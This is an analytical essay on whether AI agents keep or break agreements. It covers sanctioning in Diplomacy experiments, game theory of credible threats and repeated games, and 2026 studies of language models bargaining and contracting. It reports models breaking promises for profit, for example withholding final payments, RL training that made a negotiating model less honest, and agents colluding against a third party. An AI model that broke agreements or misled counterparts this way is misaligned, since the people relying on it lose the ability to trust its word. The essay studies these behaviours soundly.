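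## Whether sanctioning can sustain itself

The Learned Deviator keeps nearly all its contracts because Kramár and colleagues programmed its opponents to always retaliate, even when this hurts their own chances of winning. An agent built only to win would have to decide after each breach whether retaliating would help it win. If it usually would not, other players would have little reason to expect it to retaliate.

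### Threats that nobody would carry out

Suppose France and Italy have a Peace contract and each cares only about its own chance of winning. France decides whether to keep the contract. If France breaks it, Italy decides whether to carry on with its own plans or attack France instead. The values in this example are invented.

| France | Italy's response | France's chance | Italy's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
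| Keeps the contract | None needed | 17% | 17% |
| Breaks it | Carries on | 20% | 11% |
| Breaks it | Retaliates | 13% | 9% |

Italy loses 6 percentage points when France breaks the contract. Retaliating would take 7 points from France, but Italy would lose another 2, so it does better not to retaliate. France can work this out in advance, so it expects 20% from a breach rather than the 13% it would get if Italy retaliated, and it breaks the contract.

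A threat is credible if the player making it would want to carry it out when the time came. Italy's threat to retaliate is not credible, but it can still be part of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. If France expects retaliation, it keeps the contract, because 17% is better than 13%. Italy then never has to retaliate, so it loses nothing by planning to and has no reason to change its strategy.

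In 1965, the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter standard that excludes equilibria resting on empty threats. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the players' strategies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, even points the players expect never to reach. Italy's best choice after a breach is to carry on without punishing France, so the only subgame perfect equilibrium in the example is the one in which France breaks the contract and goes unpunished.

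A Sanctioning Agent playing Italy would choose differently, because it subtracts France's chance of winning from its own. With α = 1, carrying on scores 11 − 20 = −9 and retaliating scores 9 − 13 = −4, so it retaliates even though this lowers its own chance of winning from 11% to 9%. If France knows Italy would retaliate, it keeps the contract. Italy then has a 17% chance of winning instead of 11%, and doesn't have to retaliate.

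That benefit depends on France looking ahead. A Conditional Deviator would break the contract anyway, and Italy would end up with 9%.

A Binary Negotiator's response is easier to believe. Refusing to sign again usually protects the victim, so even an agent that only wanted to win would often do it. Credibility is mainly a problem for active sanctions, which were also the stronger defence in the experiments.

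### The commitment behind the sanctions

Agreements in Diplomacy are fragile because players cannot commit themselves to keeping them. Two commitments that the researchers programmed into the Sanctioning Agents, to keep every contract and to punish every offender, help them solve this problem.

The experiments therefore measure how deviators fare among agents that are bound to retaliate. They do not show why an agent with a choice would bind itself to do so. This matters less if we read the study as advice to designers, who can build in whatever inclinations they like. Kramár and colleagues do describe their method as "endowing agents with the inclination to retaliate". But a designer whose agent competes with other designers' agents has a reason to leave out an inclination that sometimes makes the agent lose games.

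In these games, punishing one player does not deter the others, because none of the agents changes its behavior after seeing one player punish another. Italy would therefore gain nothing later in the game by punishing France as a warning to Austria, as a person might. Italy might still gain from weakening a dangerous rival, but the value function already counts that gain, so an ordinary agent would make the attack without any special rule for sanctions.

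### Leaving the punishment to others

Sanctions also help players who don't impose them. Any chance of winning that the sanctioner and the offender lose goes to the other players, so each player would rather someone else imposed the sanction. Social scientists call this the second-order free-rider problem. The first-order problem is that people benefit from others' cooperation without cooperating themselves. Punishment can deter that, but people can also benefit from punishment without helping to carry it out.

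Suppose France has cheated all six other players. Each victim can sanction France by giving up 1 percentage point of its own chance of winning to reduce France's by 2 points. The 3 points lost are split equally among the other five victims, who gain 0.6 points each. A victim's net gain or loss then depends on whether it sanctions France and on how many other victims do.

| Other victims who sanction | Change if this victim sanctions | Change if it does not |
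|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| 5 | +2.0 | +3.0 |

Each of the six is 2 points better off if everyone sanctions France than if nobody does. But each is always one point better off not taking part. If all six reason this way, France goes unpunished. The victims therefore face a second prisoner's dilemma, over punishing France rather than keeping contracts with it.

This dilemma fits the Diplomacy experiments only in part, because only the victim of a breach ever punishes it. When Italy is the victim of a single breach, it can't leave the punishment to anyone else. It bears the whole burden, while the bystanders share the benefit and contribute nothing because their program doesn't allow them to help. The full dilemma arises only when one player has cheated several others, as a lone Conditional Deviator among six defensive agents soon does.

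Free-riding is also possible before anyone has broken a contract. Sanctioning Agents behave exactly like Baseline Negotiators until someone cheats them, so a deviator cannot tell which of its partners would retaliate. A Baseline Negotiator among five Sanctioning Agents would probably get most of the benefit of deterrence without punishing anyone. If deviators could recognize the sanctioners, they would cheat the Baseline Negotiator first, and agents would then benefit directly from being ready to retaliate.

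### A near-equilibrium

In a supplementary analysis, Kramár and colleagues considered what might happen if a population of agents could learn whether to keep contracts and whether to sanction. They examined Sanctioning Agents that also break contracts, and the incentive to stop sanctioning when it harms the agent doing it. They conclude that a population of sanctioning agents is "only at a near-equilibrium", and write in their introduction that it is not completely stable under learning.

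In a near-equilibrium, an agent could gain a little by changing its behavior alone, whereas in a true equilibrium it could gain nothing. Game theorists formalize this as the ε-equilibrium, in which no player can raise its average payoff by more than a small amount ε. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, trace the concept to work by Roy Radner in 1980 and note the common criticism that a small average loss can add up to a large total over a long game.

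The Learned Deviator's measured advantage over the Sanctioning Agents is about one extra win in several hundred games. That hardly matters in any one game, but an agent that learned over millions of games could still drift towards breaking contracts as the Learned Deviator does. An agent might also gain more by breaking contracts in other ways, because the researchers searched only over the values of two thresholds in one rule.

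An agent could also stop sanctioning. When everyone keeps their contracts, an agent that would punish a breach plays exactly like one that would not, so neither wins more often and learning does not preserve the readiness to punish. If some agents lost that readiness by chance, breaking contracts would become more advantageous. More breaches would make sanctioning hurt the remaining sanctioners' own results more, giving them a reason to stop too. This is plausibly what Bachrach and Kramár mean when they write that such issues "can gradually erode cooperation". The process could be very slow, since agents that rarely meet a breach have little to learn from.

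### Why repetition can make cooperation stable

Kramár and colleagues contrast their result with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players face the same dilemma repeatedly. That game can have a fully stable cooperative equilibrium.

The earlier dilemma between France and Italy shows why, if we treat its values as points scored in each round. Each player gets 17 points if both keep their agreement and 14 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that player gets 20 and the other gets 11. After each round, another follows with probability δ. Economists call δ the discount factor because it determines how much future rounds count today.

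Suppose both players use a grim trigger, so each keeps the agreement until the other breaks it and then breaks it in every later round. A player who always keeps it expects a total of

17 + 17δ + 17δ² + … = 17/(1 − δ).

A player who breaks it now gets 20 points once and 14 in every round after that:

20 + 14δ + 14δ² + … = 20 + 14δ/(1 − δ).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good if 17 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 14δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. In general, if T is the score for breaking the agreement alone, R the score when both keep it and P the score when both break it, the condition is

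δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The breach gains 3 points once and loses 3 points in every later round, so it brings no net gain if the game lasts at least one more round on average. With δ = 1/2, it lasts exactly one more on average.

The punishment in this game is credible because the victim does best by carrying it out. After a breach, each player expects the other to break the agreement from then on, and the best response is to break it too, which earns 14 points instead of 11. The victim therefore needs no special commitment to punish the offender. By contrast, Italy's sanction in the earlier example left Italy worse off than doing nothing.

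Axelrod and Hamilton (1981), in *The evolution of cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion about animals and even bacteria, which do not reason about threats. In their model, pairs of individuals face the prisoner's dilemma and have some probability of meeting again. They looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning those that rare newcomers cannot displace once most of the population uses them. From the model and a computer tournament, they concluded that cooperation based on reciprocity can get started among uncooperative individuals, do well against many other strategies and resist invasion once fully established.

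Repetition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If everyone always breaks their agreements, no single player gains by keeping one, whatever the value of δ.

### What a known end changes

Suppose both players know the game will last exactly ten rounds. In the tenth round, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both break the agreement. Since nothing they do in the ninth round can change that, both break it then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they never cooperate.

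The argument depends on the prisoner's dilemma having only one equilibrium when the players meet once. If the last round could end in a better or a worse equilibrium, the players could use the difference to reward good conduct. Benoit and Krishna (1985) proved in *Finitely Repeated Games* that, under weak conditions, a subgame perfect equilibrium of a long enough finitely repeated game can come close to any possible average payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure against the others' worst efforts. The main condition, as they restate it in 1998, is that each player has two different equilibrium payoffs in the single-round game.

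Adding a third option, total war, to the dilemma shows how this works. If both players choose war, each gets 8 points. If only one does, that player gets 12 and the other gets 6. It is an equilibrium for both to choose war, because if only one player stopped fighting, that player would drop from 8 points to 6. It is still an equilibrium for both to break the agreement, because a player who switched to war would drop from 14 points to 12.

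With two rounds to play, the players can plan to keep the agreement in round one and let round two depend on whether they did. If both kept it, both break it in round two and get 14 points each. If either broke it, both go to war and get 8 each. A player who follows the plan gets 17 + 14 = 31 points, while one who breaks the agreement in round one gets 20 + 8 = 28. Keeping the agreement in round one is now worthwhile, and the threat of war is credible because neither player would want to be the only one to stop fighting. Nothing can still make them keep the agreement in the final round.

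The same theory offers an answer to second-order free-riding. In the strategies that Benoît and Krishna construct, the other players hold an offender to a low payoff for a fixed number of rounds. A player who doesn't take part becomes the next target. Those who take part are better off afterwards than they would be as targets, so they have a reason to punish even at a loss to themselves. The Diplomacy agents have no such rule. Nobody checks whether a victim has sanctioned an offender, and a victim that ignores a breach loses nothing by it.

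Credible punishments can still fail if the players are free to talk. In both the open-ended game and the two-round game with total war, the planned punishment hurts the victim as well as the offender, so after a breach the two might agree not to carry it out. *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoit and Krishna, 1993) studies equilibria that hold even when players can renegotiate in this way. As the game gets longer, the payoffs from these equilibria approach either a single point or a connected range of outcomes in which no player can gain unless another loses. Sanctioning Agents avoid the problem only because their rule doesn't allow for a settlement.

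A game with no fixed last round does not guarantee cooperation either. Benoît and Krishna describe a prisoner's dilemma that could go on forever, but in which the chance of another round falls towards one half. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets −3 and the other gets x. With x = 5 cooperation is impossible, because the formula requires δ to be at least 3/5 and the chance of another round eventually drops below that. With x = 4 the formula requires only 1/2, and the chance always stays above that, so cooperation is possible if the chance falls slowly enough.

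Diplomacy resembles the case with x = 5 more than the standard iterated game. It has no fixed last turn, but the expected number of remaining turns falls as one player approaches 18 centres. A threat to act later in the same game can't deter a breach that wins the game at once. The Learned Deviator's late breaches are consistent with this, though noisy estimates and the changing balance of power also affect when it breaches.

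It is unknown whether Diplomacy has any subgame perfect equilibrium in which players usually keep their contracts. Kramár and colleagues write that solving for such an equilibrium could help build capable agents. But they estimate the size of the game tree, which contains every way a game could unfold, at about 10^900, compared with 10^123 for chess. The repeated-game results do not apply directly to Diplomacy, because the position changes every turn and a player can be eliminated.

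### Repeated play, reputation and courts

Kramár and colleagues suggest three more mechanisms that might keep learning agents from gradually becoming less cooperative. Each would add something missing from a single game among Sanctioning Agents.

If agents played several games against the same opponents, a breach on the last turn of one game could be punished in the next. All six opponents might refuse to deal with a deviator that had won the first game by a breach. It would then be in much the same position as the silent agent that played six negotiators with Peace contracts and won 9.7% of games, 4.6 points below an even share. That loss is larger than the Learned Deviator's gain of about 2 points per game with a breach, which is based on a rough estimate that it broke contracts in one game out of ten. But a breach that turned a 60% chance of winning into a certain win would gain 40 points,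 and it would take about nine games of exclusion to cancel that out.

Repeated play would also give victims a selfish reason to punish, since a sanction in one game might lead to better treatment in the next. The agents would have to remember each other between games and adjust their play to what happened. If they knew which game was the last, the problem of the known end would return, although Diplomacy may well have the multiple equilibria that let finite games avoid it. For instance, the other players might treat France as the common enemy in one equilibrium and Italy in another.

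A reputation system would let players learn who had cheated others. If Austria knew that France had cheated Italy, it could refuse to deal with France too, and France could lose all its partners at once. The victim would also not have to do all the punishing alone, because refusing to deal with a likely cheat is often in the other players' own interest, while attacking it may not be. And if players remembered who retaliates, a player that weakened itself by punishing a cheat could make up the loss by discouraging the next offender.

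A reputation system would be fairly easy to build in these games. Everyone sees the orders, so a public list of contracts would let every player verify every breach. Where agreements are vague or private, players would have to rely on accusations, which could be false. Kramár and colleagues also cite earlier work on indirect reciprocity, in which individuals help those who have helped others, and on tagging, in which agents use visible labels to help decide whom to cooperate with. Even a perfect reputation system would not deter a breach that ends the game, unless players' records carried over to later games.

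Courts would directly provide the missing commitment. Kramár and colleagues mention judicial remedies for breach of contract among the ways people deal with the problem. In the example at the start of this section, any penalty worth more than 3 points would make France keep the contract, even on the last turn and even if it never met Italy again. Italy would not have to decide whether to punish France. The court could also order France to compensate Italy, whereas a sanction never compensates the victim.

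Outside enforcement would also change the game most. With large enough penalties, contracts would be close to the binding ones that the Baseline Negotiators signed in the first experiments, and there would be little left to learn about trust. Beyond a board game, a court also needs a reason to punish when punishing is against its own interests. People pay judges and police to do this and usually make them answerable to someone else. A program could enforce contracts between agents automatically, but only if the agents could not alter or avoid it.

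## Agents that learned to keep or break agreements by training

Kramár and colleagues froze their networks, so their games cannot show how training changes how an agent treats its agreements. Other researchers have let agents learn while they make deals, mostly in games much simpler than Diplomacy. One of the first such experiments came from DeepMind in 2020. Two of its researchers, Tom Eccles and Yoram Bachrach, later worked on the Diplomacy contracts.

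### Alliances that never formed

In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) asked whether agents that learn only from their own results would discover alliances. In their Gifting game, each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On every turn, a player either gives one of these chips to another player or discards it. The game ends when no player has chips of its own colour. The player with the most chips then wins one point, and players who tie share it.

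If everyone discards everything, all three finish with no chips and get 1/3 each. If two players give each other one chip and everyone discards the rest, those two tie for first place and get 1/2 each. But a player who takes a chip and gives nothing back wins outright. The rules give the two players these payoffs for a single exchange.

| | Partner gives | Partner discards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
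| Agent discards | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, but the third player loses whenever the other two cooperate. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train three agents that had no way to make agreements, and repeated the training from ten random starting points. The agents stopped giving gifts, and the games ended in three-way draws.

The researchers then replaced one agent with a program that copied the other. The remaining agent learned to give because the program returned its gifts, and the two shared the win. Tuning the Learned Deviator similarly adjusted an agent to opponents whose reactions the researchers had written. An agent could adapt to a partner that reciprocated, but two learning agents did not learn to reciprocate with each other.

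The problem is common in games of this type. Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 random three-player games with two actions per player. In 54% of them, one player could play a fixed strategy that left the other two in a social dilemma, where temptation or fear gives each a reason not to cooperate. In one such game, a player loses if the other two both pick the opposite action. If one player always picks the same action, the other two can both pick the opposite and get 1/2 each. They usually learned to copy the first player instead, which gave all three players 1/3 each.

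### Signing contracts, and paying for breaking them

The researchers then added contracts. On each turn, a player could name a partner, an action it promised to take and an action it wanted in return. If two players made matching offers, the program let each player take only the action it had promised, much as a Diplomacy contract restricts a Baseline Negotiator's policy. Unlike the Diplomacy agents, these agents learned what to offer by reinforcement learning.

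Two agents that could sign contracts soon learned to exchange chips and shut out a third agent that could not. When all three could sign, they competed for partners. In 50 games played after training, agents that signed more gifting contracts tended to finish with more chips.

In a further experiment, agents could break contracts. An agent had six time steps to do what it had promised, and if it failed, the program deducted one point from its reward. In the single exchange above, an agent that took a chip and gave nothing back would now get 1 − 1 = 0, compared with 1/2 for keeping the contract. If its partner also broke the contract, it would get 1/3 − 1 = −2/3, compared with 0 for keeping it. Any penalty above half a point would have made keeping the contract the better choice in both cases.

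Even so, the agents had trouble learning to sign contracts. An untrained agent acts almost at random, so it often breaks its contracts and is fined. It can then learn to avoid contracts before it learns to fulfil them. To prevent this, the researchers made the agents propose a randomly chosen contract with a probability of at least 50% during training. The agents first learned to sign contracts in which both sides promised to discard, which gained them nothing, and later learned to sign contracts to exchange chips.

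They exchanged fewer chips than agents with binding contracts did. Hughes and colleagues think this is because agents did not always keep their contracts, so some of the original fear and greed remained. Still, the experiment is good evidence that training can teach agents to honour agreements they are able to break, provided that something outside the agents punishes every breach, so the victims do not have to act. Hughes and colleagues left for future work the question of whether contracts could emerge and last without imposed enforcement.

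### Contracts that change the reward

A contract can also change the reward for an action instead of forbidding it. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward between agents, and the rule takes effect only if all the others accept. Agents may still take any action, but the transfers that the rule sets for it happen automatically.

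Their simplest example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets −3 and the other gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which a player who doesn't cooperate pays the other 1.5. If only one cooperates, both now get −1.5. Under the contract, a player whose opponent cooperates gets −1 by cooperating and −1.5 by not cooperating. If the opponent doesn't cooperate, those payoffs are −1.5 and −2. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

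Such contracts can get agents to do things that none of them would promise to do without payment. In a game called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if someone keeps a nearby river clean. Cleaning itself earns no reward. An agent would refuse a contract of the kind Hughes and colleagues used if it had to clean while the others ate, but it may accept one that pays it for each piece of rubbish it removes.

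Christoffersen and colleagues prove that, with a wide enough choice of contracts, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the largest possible total reward. The proof relies on the strong conditions that all agents see the full state of the game and that only one of them may propose a contract. If two or more can propose, the result may not hold. The proposer can also keep the whole gain, leaving the others no better off than if they had refused.

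The researchers tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In the harder games, agents that learned to propose contracts and to play under them at the same time often did poorly. The researchers therefore trained agents under randomly chosen contracts for the first nine-tenths of training, so that they learned how to act under each. They then froze that behavior and trained the agents to propose and accept contracts. Agents trained this way earned more in total than separately trained agents without contracts in every game except two-agent Harvest, where there was enough food for both and little conflict.

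The agents learned to make good use of contracts, but the study cannot show whether they would keep their word. Christoffersen and colleagues point out that their contracts leave "no concept of 'breaking' a contract", because an agent that takes a discouraged action always incurs exactly the agreed penalty.

### Learning what to punish

Agents can also learn to enforce good conduct among themselves. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) trained agents that could punish one another with a "zapping" beam. The agents made no promises, and they faced problems in which each could gain by free-riding on the others' work. Each agent's color changed with its recent behavior, so the others could see what it had been doing.

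Every agent also had a record of all the sanctions in the group and of the times when an agent could have zapped another but did not. Each agent used this record to train a classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would disapprove of what the agent sees. The researchers gave the agents a built-in motive to punish whatever the classifier predicted the group would punish.

Free-riding fell in two such problems, and the agents earned more on average. Small patterns that arose by chance early in training grew as more agents began to punish the same behavior. This helped the agents cooperate and settle on a shared way of doing so, though not necessarily the best one, since a group could just as well come to enforce a less useful rule.

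Köster and colleagues (2022) showed that a hand-crafted classifier could help agents learn both to follow rules and to enforce them. Vinitsky and colleagues built on this work by replacing that classifier with a learned one. Their agents therefore learned what counts as an offence, whereas the contract defines this for a Sanctioning Agent. In both cases, however, the researchers gave the agents a motive to punish, so the agents did not have to discover that punishing was worthwhile despite its drawbacks, or learn not to leave it to others.

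### Bargaining agents that became less honest

More recent work uses language models, which can negotiate in ordinary sentences. *Used Car Salesbots* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of how training affects their honesty. A buyer and a seller bargain over a cheap item, such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer has a limit on how much they should pay, and the seller has a limit on how little they should accept. The difference between these limits is the surplus they divide. In every round, both send a message and name a price. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the sale goes through automatically at the midpoint between the two prices.

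The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit. Another language model, GPT-5.2, rated how truthful the informed side was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helpfulness even against its own interest. A score of 2 meant withholding information without misleading anyone. When only one side was informed, five existing models scored between 1.0 and 1.3, so they were misleading even without extra training. Even so, the uninformed side usually got the larger share, apparently because it opened with demanding offers and the informed side moved towards those offers.

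Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, with two methods of reinforcement learning. They rewarded the model only for its own share of the surplus, and a failed negotiation earned it nothing. They did not reward lying, and they added a small penalty for drifting far from the model's original behavior.

| Which side they trained | Change in price, as a share of the surplus | Change in that side's honesty score |
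|---|---|---|
| Buyer only | About 0.45 lower | 0.35 lower |
| Seller only | 0.35 or 0.47 higher, depending on the method | Up to 0.72 lower |

These figures come from negotiations in which the trained side knew the other side's limit. One of the trained sellers pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by agreeing.

When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, prices shifted in the seller's favour and fewer negotiations ended in a sale. The two sides together lost up to 14% of the available surplus compared with the untrained model. In negotiations where neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty score fell by 0.24 to 0.43.

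Honesty fell as bargaining got tougher, but the results don't show that lying produced the gains. In one example, the offers became much more aggressive after joint training, while the messages were almost the same pleasantries as before. The judge saw the whole negotiation, so it may have given some agents lower scores partly because of their prices. The training also covered only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

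Other work confirms that this kind of training can make a model a much stronger negotiator. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model progressed from naive bargaining to sophisticated persuasion and earned more than twice the reward of leading general-purpose models. But a higher reward doesn't show whether the persuasion was truthful.

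In *Used Car Salesbots*, every sale went through automatically, so neither the buyer nor the seller could break an agreement. The study therefore tests whether agents are sincere while negotiating, not whether they keep their word afterwards.

### Promises with no penalty

Several studies from 2026 let language models break their word, but they test finished models without training them further. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine models play six simple games with three to five players. Each player publicly announced an action and then privately chose one. The researchers measured each player's temptation to deviate in the same way as the Conditional Deviator's φ, but these games are small enough to calculate it exactly.

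On average, the models departed from what they had announced in 56.6% of cases. In the games with two possible actions, they did so more than 70% of the time when they stood to gain from it. Most of the time, they did not acknowledge in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise.

But the researchers assigned these promises to the models so that every model would face the same choices. Shi and colleagues argue that models which break assigned promises would probably break their own as well. That may be right, but a model could also treat an announcement it never chose as background information. The 56.6% also includes deviations that hurt the model or helped the group, so it is not a rate of profitable betrayal.

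In Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, the models chose their own promises. Two copies of the same model each tried to cross a small board of red and blue squares, paying a chip of the matching colour for every move. One player started with red chips and the other with blue, and each also had two green chips for the neutral start and goal squares. A player could promise to pay for some of the other's moves later and then refuse when the time came. A player who reached the goal scored five points for each chip it had left, so refusing could save points.

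Players failed to honour 32% of these promised payments on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures may have been accidental, since a player could run out of chips. But the range suggests that models given the same rules can treat promises very differently. The experiment cannot show which part of their training is responsible.

The researchers also let the models negotiate contracts that a program carried out automatically. On boards where each player needed the other's help, both reached the goal in 79% of games with these contracts, compared with 61% without a contract. When a language model had to interpret the players' conversation and decide which moves it covered, both reached the goal in only 46% of games. The players relied too heavily on incomplete agreements and made fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

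Contracts mainly helped the weaker player. On boards where only one player needed help, that player's average reward rose by 68%, while the stronger player did not clearly benefit. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models agreed to balanced terms when the stronger player could have asked for more.

### Breaking a contract for profit

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) comes closest to the Diplomacy experiments. In its simulation, a customer and a supplier agree on deliveries and payments over 11 weeks that alternate between payment and production. Nothing forces the customer to pay or the supplier to deliver, and they cannot renegotiate.

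To study breaches separately from negotiation, the researchers gave 180 ready-made contracts to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. They also wrote programs to play the other side. One kept the contract until it detected a breach and then stopped dealing, much like a Binary Negotiator. Another never paid or delivered anything. The models' main instructions were simply to maximize their own earnings.

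Against the program that kept its contracts, the models broke the agreement first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing as a customer, had the highest rate. It typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods, and earned about 6% more than a customer that kept the contract. As suppliers, the models broke the contract first in the following shares of games.

| Supplier | Games in which it broke the contract first | Average profit |
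|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| Program that tries to keep the contract | 2.8% | 49.0 |

Gemini's result shows that breaking contracts did not guarantee a higher profit. Some breaches were mistakes or resulted from shortages. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of the suppliers'. The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty does not explain the overall pattern.

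Against the program that never paid or delivered, most models stopped cooperating in 89.5% to 100% of the relevant games, depending on the model and its role. Some were slow to stop: as a supplier, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 units of profit first, while GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. Stopping was also the victim's most profitable response, which makes it a credible form of retaliation rather than a costly sanction.

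Sajja and Zimmermann also added instructions. The largest effects came from telling the models not to break a contract first, or telling them that they would deal with the same partner again. Such instructions reduced breach rates to between 2.8% and 13.1%. Customers then earned roughly as much as the program that kept its contracts, but suppliers earned much less. A model's conduct can therefore depend heavily on what it is told about future dealings, or on what it is asked to do, without any change to its training.

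### Deals that carry over

In most of these studies, an agent never meets its partner again. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) made models deal with one another repeatedly. Several coding agents each had their own programs to write but shared one computer to run them on. They bid for time on it, sent private messages and then voted on who should go first. An agent could promise to give way and later vote for itself. After each task, each agent wrote a report that it could use in the next one.

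Some agents kept promises even when breaking them would have brought an immediate advantage. They cited their reputation, the favours they owed or their past actions. One wrote that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Agents needed memory from one task to the next to behave this way, and the behaviour was more common in newer, more capable models.

This fits the idea that repeated dealings support cooperation, though the evidence depends partly on interpretation. The researchers used a language model to help sort the agents' messages into 21 categories, and an agent that talks about its reputation may have voted as it did for other reasons. The promises could also harm outsiders. Kumar and colleagues found pairs of agents that favoured each other over a third with an equally good claim, as the parties to most contracts in Diplomacy do.

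### Comparison with the Diplomacy agents

The studies differ in whether an agent could break an agreement, what it stood to gain, who could punish it and what training changed.

| Study | Was a breach possible? | Did it pay? | Who could punish it? | What changed with training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy, Learned Deviator | Yes | At selected moments | The victims, by a hand-written rule | Tuning two numbers led it to keep over 99% of contracts |
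| Hughes and colleagues, binding contracts | No | – | Nobody needed to | Agents learned to sign and exchange |
| Hughes and colleagues, contracts with fines | Yes | No, because of the fine | The game itself | Agents learned to sign and keep contracts, though not perfectly |
| Christoffersen and colleagues | No | – | Automatic transfers | Agents learned to propose contracts and cooperate |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | No agreements | Free-riding could pay | The other agents | Agents learned what to punish, and free-riding fell |
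| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | No, but agents could mislead | Unclear | Nobody, except by refusing a sale | Agents bargained harder and became less honest |
| Shi and colleagues | Yes | Often | Nobody | No training |
| Wyse and colleagues, promises | Yes | It could save chips | The partner, by refusing later help | No training |
| Sajja and Zimmermann | Yes | Often | The partner, by stopping | No training |
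| Kumar and colleagues | Yes | Sometimes, at once | Other agents, in later dealings | No training, but agents had memory |

Binding contracts gave agents an advantage in both Gifting and Diplomacy. In Gifting, agents that could sign them took everything from one that could not, and Diplomacy's negotiators likewise won at the expense of a silent player. The newer result is that agents can learn by themselves to use such contracts.

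The Learned Deviator and GPT-5.6 Sol also broke agreements at similar points. The Learned Deviator waited until its partners could do little to retaliate, and GPT-5.6 Sol withheld the last payment, when the supplier had nothing left to withhold. Nobody gave GPT-5.6 Sol a rule for choosing that moment, but it was easy to find because the contract listed the payments in advance. The Diplomacy agents had to judge from the board how much their partners could still do.

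The difference in compliance is much smaller than the difference in breach rates. Each game in the supplier simulation has one contract for all 11 weeks, so a single missed payment counts as a broken agreement. Customers complied on 83% to 94% of turns before the other side had broken the contract. The Learned Deviator's rate in Diplomacy was more than 99%, but that figure includes many Peace contracts, which are easy to keep.

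None of these experiments trained an agent to decide whether to punish a broken agreement when doing so would leave it worse off. In Gifting, the game imposed the fines, Vinitsky and colleagues built in the motive to punish, and a supplier that stopped delivering saved money. These experiments therefore don't test whether learning agents would leave enforcement to others.

Tuning made the Diplomacy deviator keep nearly all its contracts, while reinforcement learning made bargaining agents less honest. The penalties for dishonesty can explain much of this difference. The deviator's opponents would retaliate for the rest of the game if it broke a contract, whereas a buyer that found out the seller had misled it could only walk away.

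The results of joint training are harder to reconcile with those from Diplomacy. The Diplomacy search could always fall back on never breaking a contract, but two agents that learn at the same time have no such protection. The bargaining model lost sales when it trained against itself. The agents in Gifting learned to discard their chips for a third of a point each, although any two of them could have had half a point each.

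## What the results show about incentives in trained agents

The Diplomacy experiments bear on a common worry that an agent pursuing a goal will keep an agreement only while doing so helps it reach that goal. The worry can be stated as an argument with four premises.

1. The agent chooses the action it expects to bring the most success.
2. Some agreements become costly to keep.
3. The agent can tell when this has happened.
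4. Nothing else in the agent favours keeping agreements.
5. So the agent breaks an agreement once it becomes costly.

### Why an agent might break its agreements

Kramár and colleagues built the first premise into their agents. Every agent that uses Sampled Best Responses (SBR) tries to maximize its success over some set of actions, because SBR picks the candidate action with the highest estimated chance of winning. The estimates came from training, but the researchers wrote the rule that uses them. A network that plays directly from its policy doesn't compare actions this way when it moves, although training may have led it to act much as if it did.

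The experiments give the best evidence for the second premise. Conditional Deviators and Baseline Negotiators shared the same networks and negotiated in the same way, yet the deviators won two or three times as often. The Baseline Negotiators therefore missed many wins by keeping every contract. But this disadvantage depends on how other players respond. Against six Sanctioning Agents, an agent that kept every contract did about as well as the best deviator the researchers could find.

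The evidence for the third premise is mixed. A Conditional Deviator's estimate of its gain from breaking an agreement, φ, was accurate enough to give it a large advantage over Baseline Negotiators. When Sanctioning Agents were the majority, a deviator using the same estimate won less often than they did, because φ leaves out later retaliation. The agent could predict the immediate benefit of a breach but not whether the breach would help it win the game. The Learned Deviator's tuned thresholds partly corrected this, but the agent did not work them out during play.

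The conclusion depends on the fourth premise, which the researchers also built in. A Baseline Negotiator pursues victory with the same SBR and value function as a deviator, and keeps its contracts only because its program rules out the forbidden actions. Earlier training could not have made either agent more or less inclined to keep its word, because the networks never saw a contract. The experiments therefore do not show whether training produces agents that fit the fourth premise. Language models clearly differ from one another in this respect, since some broke their promises far more often than others under the same rules.

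If all four premises hold, the conclusion follows almost by definition. The Conditional Deviator is little more than the premises written as a program. The experiments add a measurement of how well that program does, and against which opponents.

### Why sanctions might make agents reliable

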